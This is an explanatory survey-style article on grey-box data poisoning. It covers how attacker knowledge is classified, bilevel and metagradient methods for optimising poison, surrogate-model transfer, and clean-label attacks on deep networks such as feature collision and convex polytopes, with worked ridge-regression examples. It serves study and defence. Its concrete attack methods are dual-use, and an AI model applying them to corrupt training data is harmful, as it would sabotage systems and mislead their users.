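# Grey-box data poisoning: attacks that use partial knowledge of how a model is trained

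## What a poisoning attacker may know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers classify these attacks by how much the attacker knows about the victim's data, training procedure and model. A white-box attacker knows all of this, a black-box attacker knows almost none of it, and a grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the general design of the model but not the data.

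Data poisoning predates today's large models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Cruder versions have happened in public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, counts this as real poisoning. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online tool that checked PDF files for malware and let users confirm or correct its verdicts. A user could gradually make the tool less accurate by repeatedly sending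 false corrections.

### Training, with road signs

Suppose a company wants a program that tells photographs of stop signs from photographs of speed-limit signs. It gathers 950 photographs from the web and gives each a label. To the program a photograph is a list of numbers x, called features; for images these are usually just the pixel values. A very simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

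f(x) = w · x + b

If the total is positive, the answer is "stop sign", otherwise "speed limit". The weights and the constant are the model's parameters, the numbers that it learns. Training starts from poor values and adjusts them in many small steps so as to lower an objective:

L(D, w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ, w) + λΩ(w)

Here D is the set of n labelled photographs, and ℓ is the loss, which is small when the model's answer fits the label y and large when it does not. The term Ω(w) is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. This penalty, called regularisation, is meant to keep the model from fitting chance features of these particular photographs.

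The company picks λ before training, which makes it a hyperparameter. The learning rate (the size of each step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data) are also hyperparameters. A deep neural network has many layers of weighted sums, while this classifier has one, and it often has millions of parameters. The layout of its layers is its architecture. Training also starts with a random seed, the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the photographs. Two training runs that differ only in the seed usually end with different weights, even if both models are equally good at reading signs.

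Now an attacker, without breaking into any system, posts 50 doctored photographs where the company's collection software will find them. The training set grows to 1,000 photographs, and the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, is 5%. The company trains as before, but training now lowers the objective on all 1,000 photographs, so the 50 doctored ones also shift the weights. The limit that researchers place on the poisoning rate is partly a convention. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) note that earlier work rarely considered rates above 20%, because an attacker can reasonably control only a small share of the contributors to a crowdsourced data set, for example.

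### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can change

An attacker can use the 50 photographs for different goals. In indiscriminate poisoning, they shift the boundary between the two classes so that the model misreads signs in general. In targeted poisoning, they make the model misread only chosen inputs, such as one photograph of the stop sign at one junction. In backdoor poisoning, they teach the model to respond to a trigger. The doctored photographs show stop signs with a small yellow sticker and carry the label "speed limit", so the model learns to classify any stop sign with such a sticker as a speed limit. To use the trigger, the attacker must also get such a sticker onto a sign. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test data.

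Security engineers describe indiscriminate poisoning as a violation of availability, since the system stops being useful, and the other two as violations of integrity. Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguish attackers who want a particular wrong answer from those who will accept any. This distinction doesn't arise with two kinds of sign, where only one wrong answer is possible, but with forty kinds there are thirty-nine, and causing a particular one is a different problem from causing any error.

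An attacker's capabilities are separate from the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues list six: control of training data, control of the model's parameters, control of test data, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and "label limit", a restriction on the attacker's control over labels. Data poisoning relies on control of training data, and the label limit greatly affects which attacks are possible. If the company takes labels from the web along with the pictures, the attacker can label stop signs as speed limits. An attack that changes only labels is called label flipping. If the company's own staff label the pictures, the attacker can alter only the pixels, and each altered photograph has to look like what its label says. This is called clean-label poisoning. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives malware detection as the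 natural example, because a malware author can submit a program to the training set, but the engineers who train the detector decide whether to label it malicious.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their ability to alter the training data. Someone might have a full description of the company's training procedure and still be able to post only 50 photographs. Knowledge matters because the harm a doctored photograph does depends on a training run that has not yet happened. To choose effective poison, the attacker must predict how it will affect the model trained in that run, and the attacker's information limits how accurate that prediction can be.

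### The list of things that may be known

Muñoz-González and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four entries, (D, X, f, w), with slightly different letters, and much of the later literature on poisoning has kept it:

- D, the training data: the company's 950 photographs and their labels.
- X, the feature set: whether the model works on raw pixels or on something computed from them, such as outlines or colours.
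- f, the learning algorithm, together with the objective that it minimises: a linear classifier or a neural network of a certain architecture, and which loss.
- w, the parameters after training.

A white-box attacker knows all four entries. Any other attacker has to estimate the missing ones, and the notation marks each estimate with a hat. For example, an attacker who knows that the company uses pixels and a given architecture, but has never seen its photographs, can collect other photographs of road signs. This attacker's knowledge is written (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The weights also have a hat because the attacker can only train them on substitute data. An attacker who has the company's actual data, perhaps because the data set is public, but does not know the algorithm, has (D, X, f̂, ŵ). In both cases the attacker can train a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the victim's, and hope that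 poison made using it transfers, meaning that it still works on the victim's model.

It is most useful to think of a grey-box attacker's knowledge as a list in which some entries are true and the rest are estimates. The estimates differ in quality: photographs of signs from the same country as the training data are a better estimate of that data than drawings of signs, though both are written D̂.

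The entry w is unusual in poisoning because the weights that matter do not exist yet when the attacker posts the photographs. Training on the poison will produce them. The attacker may instead have the weights of an earlier version, or those of a public model that the company downloads and fine-tunes (trains further) on its own photographs. Or the attacker may have everything needed to compute the new weights by rerunning the company's training with the poison included. To do that, the attacker would also need the hyperparameters and the seed, which are not among the four entries.

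Reviews have not classified hyperparameters consistently. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier review of attacks on machine learning, groups them with the trained parameters, under w, although the company chooses hyperparameters before training produces the parameters. Cinà and colleagues include hyperparameters, initialisation and training algorithm in what an attacker may know about the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), gives hyperparameters their own entry in a list of five. They are worth listing separately because a company can publish its architecture in a paper without the learning rate, or publish both without the seed.

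A full list of what an attacker may know also includes the defence and the test input. An attacker who knows that the company filters its photographs for outliers before training can make poison that passes the filter, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Cinà and colleagues found that earlier work does not explicitly mention knowledge of the test input, yet some attacks depend on it. To make the model misread one particular photograph of a stop sign, the attacker usually needs that photograph, and there is no reason to expect the same poison to work on a different stop sign.

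*Wild Patterns* points out that even an attacker with supposedly zero knowledge knows something. Such an attacker knows what the system is for, and so roughly what sort of data it learned from. An animal classifier, for example, has been trained on pictures of those animals. The attacker also needs some idea of the features to affect the system at all. If a malware detector works by watching programs run, adding code that never runs will change nothing. The review therefore writes even this attacker's knowledge as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), where the hats mark estimates. The difference between black-box and grey-box is then whether any entry is exact, and an attacker with four excellent estimates may be better off than one who knows a single entry exactly.

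### FAIL: features, algorithm, instances, leverage

Suciu and colleagues proposed their own scheme because the existing labels covered attackers with very different knowledge. They noticed that the "black-box" attacker in one well-known paper knew every feature the victim used, while the "black-box" attacker in another had only the raw data. Real systems fit neither description. A commercial malware detector, for example, might use a publicly known architecture, private data from customers' computers, some features that are easy to guess (the system calls a program makes), and others that are undisclosed (a reputation score for the file). The scheme is named after the initials of its four dimensions.

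*Features* (F) is the set of features that the attacker can read. The victim may be able to keep some features secret, and the attacker might not see exact values. *Algorithm* (A) is the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to make the poison, which may differ from the victim's. The class of algorithm, the training procedure and the trained parameters may each be secret. *Instances* (I) is the set of labelled training examples available to the attacker, who may have all of the victim's examples, some of them, or only examples collected independently. *Leverage* (L) is the set of features that the attacker can modify.

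An attacker who doesn't know the victim's features or uses the wrong algorithm has only an approximate surrogate model, so any forecast of the poison's effect is also approximate. An attacker with too few training instances may place poison in regions that look empty but contain data in the victim's larger set, and so overestimate the damage. Limited leverage restricts where the attacker can place poison, and the attacker may need more poisoned examples to compensate. Suciu and colleagues went on to measure some of these effects.

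The first three dimensions correspond closely to X, f with w, and D. Leverage is the main advance over the older list. It describes the attacker's capability, distinguishing features the attacker can change from those the attacker only knows. The paper's example is software that predicts which security flaws criminals will exploit, partly from what people write about them on Twitter. An attacker can post tweets but cannot edit the official vulnerability databases that supply other features, even if the attacker knows what they contain. Features also get more attention than in most work on images, where everybody knows that the inputs are pixels. According to the paper, security companies tend to protect themselves by hiding features rather than algorithms, so experiments that vary only the algorithm test a kind of secrecy that this industry relies on less. The scheme has no separate dimension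 for hyperparameters or the seed, and it treats defences as constraints on the attack.

### NIST's definitions

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps the three familiar labels and defines them broadly. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. This category includes adaptive attacks, in which the analyst explicitly tracks knowledge of the defences. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, and may be able to query the model but has no other information about how the victim trained it.

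Grey-box attacks cover the whole range between white-box and black-box, and the taxonomy refers to the scheme of Suciu and colleagues for classifying them. Its examples are an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. It also lists two common assumptions, that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training data and that the attacker knows how the victim computes features. The second is a strong assumption in finance, health care or computer security, where feature extraction is a large part of the work.

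These definitions are sensible, but they make grey-box a very broad category. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the same month, uses the term in much the same way. Its example is an attacker who has the public model that the victim starts from but not the fine-tuning data. In the road-sign case, that attacker would know the architecture and the exact starting weights. An attacker who knew only the architecture would know much less but would still count as grey-box.

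### One label, several attackers

Papers apply the three labels differently, and not only in borderline cases. Zheng and Li (2021), in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, call an attack grey-box if the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its weights, and black-box if the attacker knows neither. They consider the grey-box assumption mild because only a limited number of architectures reach high accuracy, so a random guess might be close to the right one. Their definition does not cover how much of the training data the attacker has seen.

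Jagielski and colleagues poison linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price or a dose of medicine, rather than a class. Their "black-box" attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data, and uses substitute data instead. On the list this is (D̂, X, f, ŵ), which *Wild Patterns* gives as a standard grey-box attack. *Wild Patterns* also counts (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) as grey-box, but Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) call the same combination black-box in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The abbreviation "LK-SL", for limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, is also used inconsistently. It means an attacker with the true training data in Muñoz-González and colleagues, but an attacker with substitute data in *Wild Patterns*, a paper from the same year.

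Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, also attack linear regression and call their attacker grey-box. In a footnote, they state that Jagielski and colleagues had made the same assumptions but mislabelled them as black-box. Alina Oprea is an author of both papers and of NIST's taxonomy. The 2020 paper defines its attacker inconsistently. In one paragraph, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has a data set from the same distribution as the training data, but doesn't know the trained parameters. In the next, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either and has no large training set. The attack as written takes the learner's loss function as an input, which fits the first description but is hard to reconcile with the second.

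Other papers define "grey-box" by what the attacker knows about the defence. Ramirez and colleagues use it for an attacker who may know the features, architecture, parameters and training data, but not the defence. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on attacks that alter inputs to a finished model rather than training data, uses the term the same way but also calls this attacker "zero-knowledge", which in *Wild Patterns* means black-box. Under most other definitions, this attacker would be almost white-box.

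Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, requires a grey-box attacker to have either the labelled data or both the training algorithm and the model's parameters. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) treats grey-box as a type of black-box attack in which the attacker can see how the model performs on each input submitted. NIST would classify this query access as a capability. Cinà and colleagues point out that "black-box" attacks that rely on surrogate models still generally assume partial knowledge of the data or the model.

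These labels are therefore of little use for comparing results, and ranking a "grey-box" success rate in one paper against a "black-box" rate in another can get the order of difficulty backwards. Interpreting a result requires knowing which entries the attacker had exactly, which were estimates, and how good the estimates were. An attack that succeeds without some piece of information shows that hiding this piece did not protect the model in that experiment, but not whether hiding the information the attacker had would have protected it. The table summarizes four of the cases above in these terms.

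| Work | Its label | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks | How to read a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Li | grey-box | architecture | trained weights | Secret weights gave too little protection. A secret architecture is a separate test. |
| Jagielski and colleagues | black-box | features, learning algorithm, substitute data | the real training data, trained weights | Secret data gave too little protection once the attacker had similar data and the right algorithm. |
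| Wen and colleagues | grey-box | learning algorithm and substitute data in one passage, neither the algorithm nor a large data set in the next | trained weights in both passages | As for Jagielski and colleagues. The written-out attack does not support the stronger claim that the algorithm can be unknown. |
| Ramirez and colleagues | grey-box | possibly features, architecture, weights and training data | the defence | The defence failed against someone who had not planned for it. Had the attack failed, an adaptive one might still succeed. |

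## Optimising poison on a surrogate model

Much of the research on poisoning writes the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels. At the inner level, the victim trains a model on data that includes the poison. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the poison that makes the resulting model as bad as possible. The technical name is bilevel optimisation:

maximise A(V, w(P)) over all P in Φ

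where w(P) is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

D is the clean training data, and L is the training objective from the road-sign example, including its penalty λΩ(w). P is the set of poisoned examples. Φ contains everything the attacker is able and willing to submit, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. A is the harm, usually the trained model's loss on V, a set of clean examples that the attacker sets aside to measure the harm. The poison does not appear in V, so it does damage only by changing the weights w(P), and the attacker therefore cannot ignore the inner level.

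In a targeted attack, V contains the inputs the attacker has chosen, each paired with the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker minimises the loss on V, so both levels of the problem are minimisations. Zhao and colleagues call this the min-min form.

The table shows what an attacker must know to write each term exactly, and what a grey-box attacker can use instead.

| Term | Knowledge it requires | Possible substitute |
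|---|---|---|
| D | the victim's training data | similar data from another source |
| the form in which D, P and V are written | the feature set X | guessed features |
| the model and the loss inside L | the learning algorithm f | another algorithm for the same task |
| λ and Ω inside L | hyperparameters | a guess, or values tuned on the substitute data |
| the minimisation | for neural networks, also the learning rate, number of epochs and seed | a training run with the attacker's own settings |
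| V | the kind of input the model will meet, or the exact target input | part of the substitute data |
| Φ | the attacker's own limits, and the victim's filters | a guess at what will pass |

The victim's final weights are not in the table because they are an output of the problem.

### The loop

Finding the very best poison is usually out of reach. According to Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, the problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It can also have several local optima, meaning poison that no small change would improve, even though quite different poison might do more harm. Attackers therefore improve the poison gradually:

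1. The attacker collects data, picks a learning algorithm and hyperparameters for the surrogate, and chooses some starting poison. In classification this is often a copy of a clean example with the wrong label.
2. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean data and the current poison together.
3. The attacker computes the metagradient, which here is the derivative of the harm with respect to every feature of the poisoned examples. It gives the direction in which a small change to the poison raises the harm fastest. Older papers call it a hypergradient.
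4. The attacker moves the poison a small step in that direction.
5. If the step has led outside Φ, the attacker moves the poison back to the nearest allowed example, which is called projection. For pixels this just means that a value of 260 becomes 255.
6. The attacker returns to step 2, and stops when the harm no longer rises.

In classification, the attacker usually keeps the labels fixed, because a label cannot change by a small amount. In regression, the response y is a number, so the attacker can optimise it along with the features. Jagielski and colleagues did this and also tried better starting points and different measures of harm. Against one house-price model, the combination produced 6.83 times the error of a baseline attack they had adapted from classification.

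For poisoning, the loop needs many training runs because it must retrain the surrogate for each step length it tries. Demontis and colleagues try up to 20 step lengths per round, and their loop typically settles after about a hundred rounds.

Computing the metagradient is the difficult part. By the chain rule, it is the product of two derivatives:

dA/dx = (dA/dw) · (dw/dx)

The factor dA/dw is an ordinary derivative of the loss. The factor dw/dx describes how the final weights would change if the attacker changed the poison slightly. Estimating it by changing one feature at a time and retraining would require an extra training run for every feature. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 features, so a single step for a single image would take 784 extra runs.

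### An example with one weight

Ridge regression fits a line to data while penalising steep slopes. Suppose the victim has ten clean points, five at x = 1, y = 1 and five at x = −1, y = −1. The victim fits a line through the origin, y = wx, by minimising

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

Without the penalty, the slope w would be exactly 1. The attacker adds one point with y = −5 and can choose its x. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the slope that training will produce:

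w = (10 − 5x) / (10 + λ + x²)

We measure harm as the squared error on the ten clean points, which is 10(1 − w)². With λ = 2 and no poison, the slope is 10/12 = 0.833 and the harm is 0.28. The most harmful position for the poison is x = 2 + √(14 + λ), which is 6 here. Adding this one point to the ten clean ones makes the fitted line fall instead of rise, with a slope of −0.417, and increases the harm to 20.1.

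Placing the point even further out would weaken the attack. A more distant point has more influence on the fitted line, but the line from the origin to (x, −5) gets flatter as x grows, so a very distant point pulls the slope towards zero.

Even this small problem has a local optimum. The loop reaches x = 6 when it starts at x = 1, but when it starts at x = −1 it stops at x = −2, where the slope is 1.25 and the harm is only 0.63, because any small move from there reduces the harm.

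### Differentiating at the training optimum

Ridge regression has a convex objective, shaped like a single bowl, and so do several other simple models. Training ends at the bottom of the bowl, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

∇L(D ∪ P, w) = 0

If the attacker shifts the poison a little, the bowl changes shape and the trained weights move to its new bottom, where the gradient is again zero. Differentiating this condition gives the missing factor without any retraining:

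dw/dx = −H⁻¹M

M measures how strongly a small shift of the poison pushes on each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective with respect to the weights. It measures how steep the sides of the bowl are, and the same push moves the bottom of a steeper bowl less. This method is called implicit differentiation because it doesn't need a formula for w itself.

In the ridge example, it gives

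dw/dx = −(5 + 2wx) / (10 + λ + x²)

At x = 1 with λ = 2, the slope w is 0.385, dw/dx is −0.444 and dA/dw is −12.3. The metagradient is the product of the two derivatives, about +5.5, so moving the point to the right increases the harm. At x = 6, the term 2wx equals −5, so the metagradient is zero and the loop stops.

This method suits a grey-box attacker because it doesn't matter how training reaches the minimum of the loss. The attacker needs to estimate λ, which appears in H, but doesn't need to know the learning rate, the number of epochs or the seed, provided that the victim trains to convergence and the loss has only one minimum.

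Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied implicit differentiation to a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. At the optimum, each training example lies exactly on the margin, violates it, or lies safely beyond it, where it has no influence on the boundary. The derivative is valid only while no example moves from one of these groups to another, so the attack takes small steps of fixed length and updates the trained classifier after each one. If the poisoned example moves safely beyond the margin, the attack makes no further progress. With a linear boundary, the harm can keep growing as the example moves away from the data, so the attacker has to limit how far it can go.

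Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained to tell one handwritten digit from another, using 100 images from the standard MNIST collection. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from an initial 2–5% to 15–20%. The initial figure already included the effect of a mislabelled image, so the rise came from optimising its pixels. The changes were visible. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened to look more like a 1. Results varied a lot between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small data sets. Their attacker had the victim's training data. They call this assumption generally unrealistic and suggest a real attacker could use a surrogate set from the same distribution, but they did not test that.

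The zero-gradient condition also lets the attacker pass both levels to a general-purpose solver as a single problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, did this for logistic regression, a common linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Their attacker knows the training data and λ, and adds poison points equal to 5% to 20% of the clean set's size. They ran a local solver from five random starting points and kept the best result. Mean accuracy fell on all eight data sets, by as much as 0.29 on one about forged banknotes. On stock-market data it fell by at most 0.012, but the clean model there was barely better than chance.

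Proving that no better poison exists is much harder. The reformulation by Costa and colleagues let a global solver establish considerably tighter upper limits on the harm within an hour, but certifying a best attack remained difficult. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) adds features such as a country or a house type, which cannot change by small steps. Costa and colleagues report that only its toy examples reached a proven global optimum. An optimised attack therefore shows that a model can be harmed at least as much as the attack harms it. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have ended at a poor local optimum.

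Implicit differentiation takes a lot of computation for large models. With p weights, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A network with 450,000 weights, which is small by current standards, would have a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. Attackers can avoid storing the Hessian by solving a system of equations using only the Hessian's products with vectors. Researchers are still looking for approximations that need less computation, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses data poisoning as a test case for one.

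These shortcuts still assume that the surrogate has been trained to the minimum of a convex loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and engineers often stop training them before the gradient is close to zero.

### Differentiating through a shortened training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the assumption that training reaches an optimum. They replaced the inner minimisation with a fixed number T of ordinary training steps:

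w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(D ∪ P, w(t))

where η is the learning rate. Each step is a formula that contains the poison, so the attacker can apply the chain rule to all T steps and find out how the final weights depend on it. The calculation runs from the last step back to the first, like the back-propagation used to train neural networks. One backward pass gives the derivative for every feature of the poisoned example.

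The ridge example shows why a short run can be enough. With λ = 2 and x = 1 as before, a run that starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.02 reaches a slope of 0.342 after three steps, compared with 0.385 at the optimum. The derivative dw/dx through those three steps is −0.373, compared with −0.444 at the optimum, and after five steps it is −0.424. The attacker only needs to know which way to move the point, and the derivative already has the right sign after three steps.

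An ordinary backward pass would need the weights from every training step, which takes a lot of memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimisation avoids this by running the training backwards. It starts from the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by adding back what each step subtracted. The published algorithm calculates this amount from the gradient at the later weights. For plain gradient descent, this is an approximation that improves as the learning rate gets smaller. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, and Muñoz-González and colleagues used values of T between 60 and 200.

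In principle, this method requires more knowledge than implicit differentiation, because its result also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the initial weights. In practice, the attacker chooses these for the surrogate and accepts the resulting error. Later methods computed exact metagradients for full training runs of deep networks, but the truncated method remains in use. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues applied it in 2026 to ridge regression and to neural networks that predict numbers.

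Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack with full knowledge of the victim. They trained classifiers on 100 emails, or on 100 programs that might be ransomware, and added as many as 20 poisoned examples. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons reached 25%. On MNIST, a poisoning rate below 6% almost doubled the error of a linear classifier for all ten digits. The attack could also cause a specific mistake, such as reading 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, with little effect on the other digits.

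The paper's title mentions deep learning, but the attack had little effect on a deep network. The authors tested it on a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, with more than 450,000 weights. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones barely changed the network's error. The same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it only to 2.1%. The authors suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, but the test used images of only three different digits and a poisoning rate of about 1%, so it is weak evidence about deep networks in general.

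### Surrogate data and surrogate learners

So far the attacker in these experiments has known the victim's data and algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues name two grey-box settings after the part that the attacker has to replace with a substitute. In the *surrogate data* setting, (D̂, X, f, ŵ), the attacker replaces the training data. In the *surrogate learner* setting, (D, X, f̂, ŵ), the attacker replaces the algorithm, either because they don't know it or because they can't optimise poison against it.

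The last case is common. Decision trees, for example, do not change smoothly when their training data changes, so they have no useful metagradient. The attacker can optimise poison on a smooth model instead and hope that it transfers.

The paper tests only surrogate learners. On the spam and ransomware data, the authors made poison with each of three algorithms and used it against the other two. Poison made on one of the two linear classifiers worked almost as well on the other, and did less but still noticeable damage to the small neural network. Poison made on the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. The more complicated surrogate was therefore the worse choice here, even though it could represent everything the linear models could. Demontis and colleagues later linked transfer to how closely the surrogate's gradients match the victim's.

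Poison did not transfer between the linear digit classifier and the convolutional network in either direction. Poison made on the linear classifier had no effect on the network, and poison made on the network harmed the linear classifier no more than random wrong labels did. The paper attributes the second failure to the changes being too small to affect a linear model. But that poison had hardly worked on the network itself, so there was little effect to transfer.

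In all these tests the attacker trained the surrogate on the same examples as the victim. The results therefore show how much not knowing the algorithm weakens the attack, and an attacker who also lacked the data could do worse.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the surrogate-data setting with linear regression. They optimised poison on a substitute training set and compared the resulting error with that of poison optimised on the real one. In four of six comparisons, poison from the substitute caused slightly more error, 1.03 to 1.30 times as much. In the other two, both on house prices, it caused 1.78 times the error for one type of regression and 0.48 times for ridge regression. Poison from the substitute can do more harm because the optimisation loop finds only local optima, so having the real data does not guarantee the most harmful poison. Jagielski and colleagues leave the poor ridge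 result for future work.

### What knowing λ is worth in the ridge example

The ridge example can also show how much a single hyperparameter matters to the attack. Suppose the victim uses λ = 11 instead of 2. Without poison, the slope is 0.476. The best position for the poisoned point is now x = 7, which moves the slope to −0.357.

An attacker who wrongly assumes λ = 2 will place the point at x = 6. The slope still falls to −0.351, and the harm is 18.2 instead of 18.4, a reduction of less than 1%. The opposite mistake, assuming λ = 11 when it is really 2, has just as little effect, giving a slope of −0.410 instead of −0.417. Near its peak, the harm changes very little with x, so a point slightly out of place does almost as much damage as the best one.

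A guess far from the true λ weakens the attack more. If λ were 1,000, the best position would be about x = 34, and a point at x = 6 would add only a third as much harm. But the clean slope would then be about 0.01, so the victim's model would be nearly useless even without an attack.

Now suppose the attacker must keep the point within the range of the clean data, so |x| can be at most 1. For any value of λ, the slope falls steadily as x increases from −1 to 1, so the best choice is always x = 1. Knowing λ would help the attacker predict the damage, since the slope would be 0.385 for λ = 2 and 0.227 for λ = 11, but it would not change the choice of poison.

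Experiments normally limit the values that poison points can take. Jagielski and colleagues scaled all features and responses between 0 and 1 and found that the most effective poison lies near the corners of the allowed region. They used this observation to build a simpler attack, StatP, which doesn't require knowing the regression algorithm or its hyperparameters. StatP draws random points with roughly the same mean and covariance as the training data and moves their features to the corners. It then queries the model and sets each response to whichever extreme causes the larger error. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) similarly argues that a well-designed rule of thumb can poison linear classifiers efficiently without solving the two-level problem.

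With many features, though, there are many corners, and the best one can depend on the data and on λ, so optimisation can still improve the attack. In the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, the optimised attack generally did more damage than StatP. The two performed similarly against ridge regression on two of the three data sets, and StatP did 11% better in one case, against another form of regression on loan data.

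## Attacks that know the architecture but not the weights

With ridge regression, an attacker who knows the data and λ can calculate the weights that the victim's training will produce. For a deep network, the attacker would also need at least the seed, which usually determines the initial weights and the random crops and reflections of the training images (data augmentation).

The effect of a poisoned image depends on the weights of the model that trains on it, and an attacker without the random seed cannot know those weights in advance. An attacker who knows the architecture can train a surrogate network and look for tiny changes to a few images that would mislead it, but such changes often exploit quirks of the surrogate's weights that other networks don't share. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that poison made on a single surrogate overfits to its weights at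 the point in training when the poison is made, and fails to steer newly initialised networks.

An attacker can download the starting weights if the victim fine-tunes a public model, but has no weights if the victim trains from scratch. The attacks in this section are clean-label, and nearly all are targeted. For example, an attacker who wants the model to call one particular photograph of a bird a dog may slightly alter a small number of correctly labelled dog photographs in the training set. Each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most ε, usually 8 or 16. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

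### Feature collision

A deep classifier has two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image x into a list of features, φ(x), and the last layer is a linear classifier, like the one for road signs, that works on those features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, based an attack on this division. The attacker takes the target t and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly give to t, and looks for an image x that solves

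minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The left-hand term pulls the features of x towards those of the target. The right-hand term keeps the pixels close to the base image, so that a person still labels it "dog", and β sets the balance between the two terms. When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary has to leave x on the dog side. The target usually ends up on that side too, because its features are almost the same.

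This can work extremely well when the attacker knows φ. Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a public network, and trained only its last layer, using 1,800 images of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets and succeeded every time, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The task was unusually easy to poison, though, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and could fit every image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible. Their attacker needed none of the victim's training data, but did need the feature extractor with its weights.

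The attack fails when the victim retrains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tried it on a small CIFAR-10 network, again starting from weights that the attacker knew, and one poisoned frog image could not make the network classify an airplane as a frog. The decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average to include the poison when layers were frozen, but it hardly moved when all of them were retrained. Training instead changed the early layers until the poisoned image had ordinary frog features again, while the airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes.

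To stop the target and the poisoned images from separating, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each poisoned image. With 50 such images, they made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Zheng and Li object that a 30% overlay can change a pixel's value by as much as 77 out of 255, and that the faint bird is easy to see. The victim network in Shafahi's experiment also started from weights that the attacker knew. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision against networks trained from scratch, it never succeeded at any poisoning rate.

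### Surrounding the target

An attacker who does not have φ can train several networks that resemble it and make poison that works on all of them. Matching the target's features exactly in every network is difficult, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, showed that it is also unnecessary. Their convex polytope attack uses k poisoned images x₁ to xₖ and m surrogates, and solves

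minimise Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

where, for each surrogate i, the coefficients cᵢⱼ are at least zero and add up to one. The inner sum is then a weighted average of the poisons' features. Such averages fill the convex polytope that has the poisons at its corners, so the attack tries to put the target inside it.

This is enough because a linear classifier's score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its scores at those points. If every poison scores higher for "dog" than for every other class, so does any point in the polytope they form. If the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier classifies all the poisons correctly and still puts the target in another class. The target therefore only has to fall within a region of the victim's feature space, which leaves more room for error than having to match a single point.

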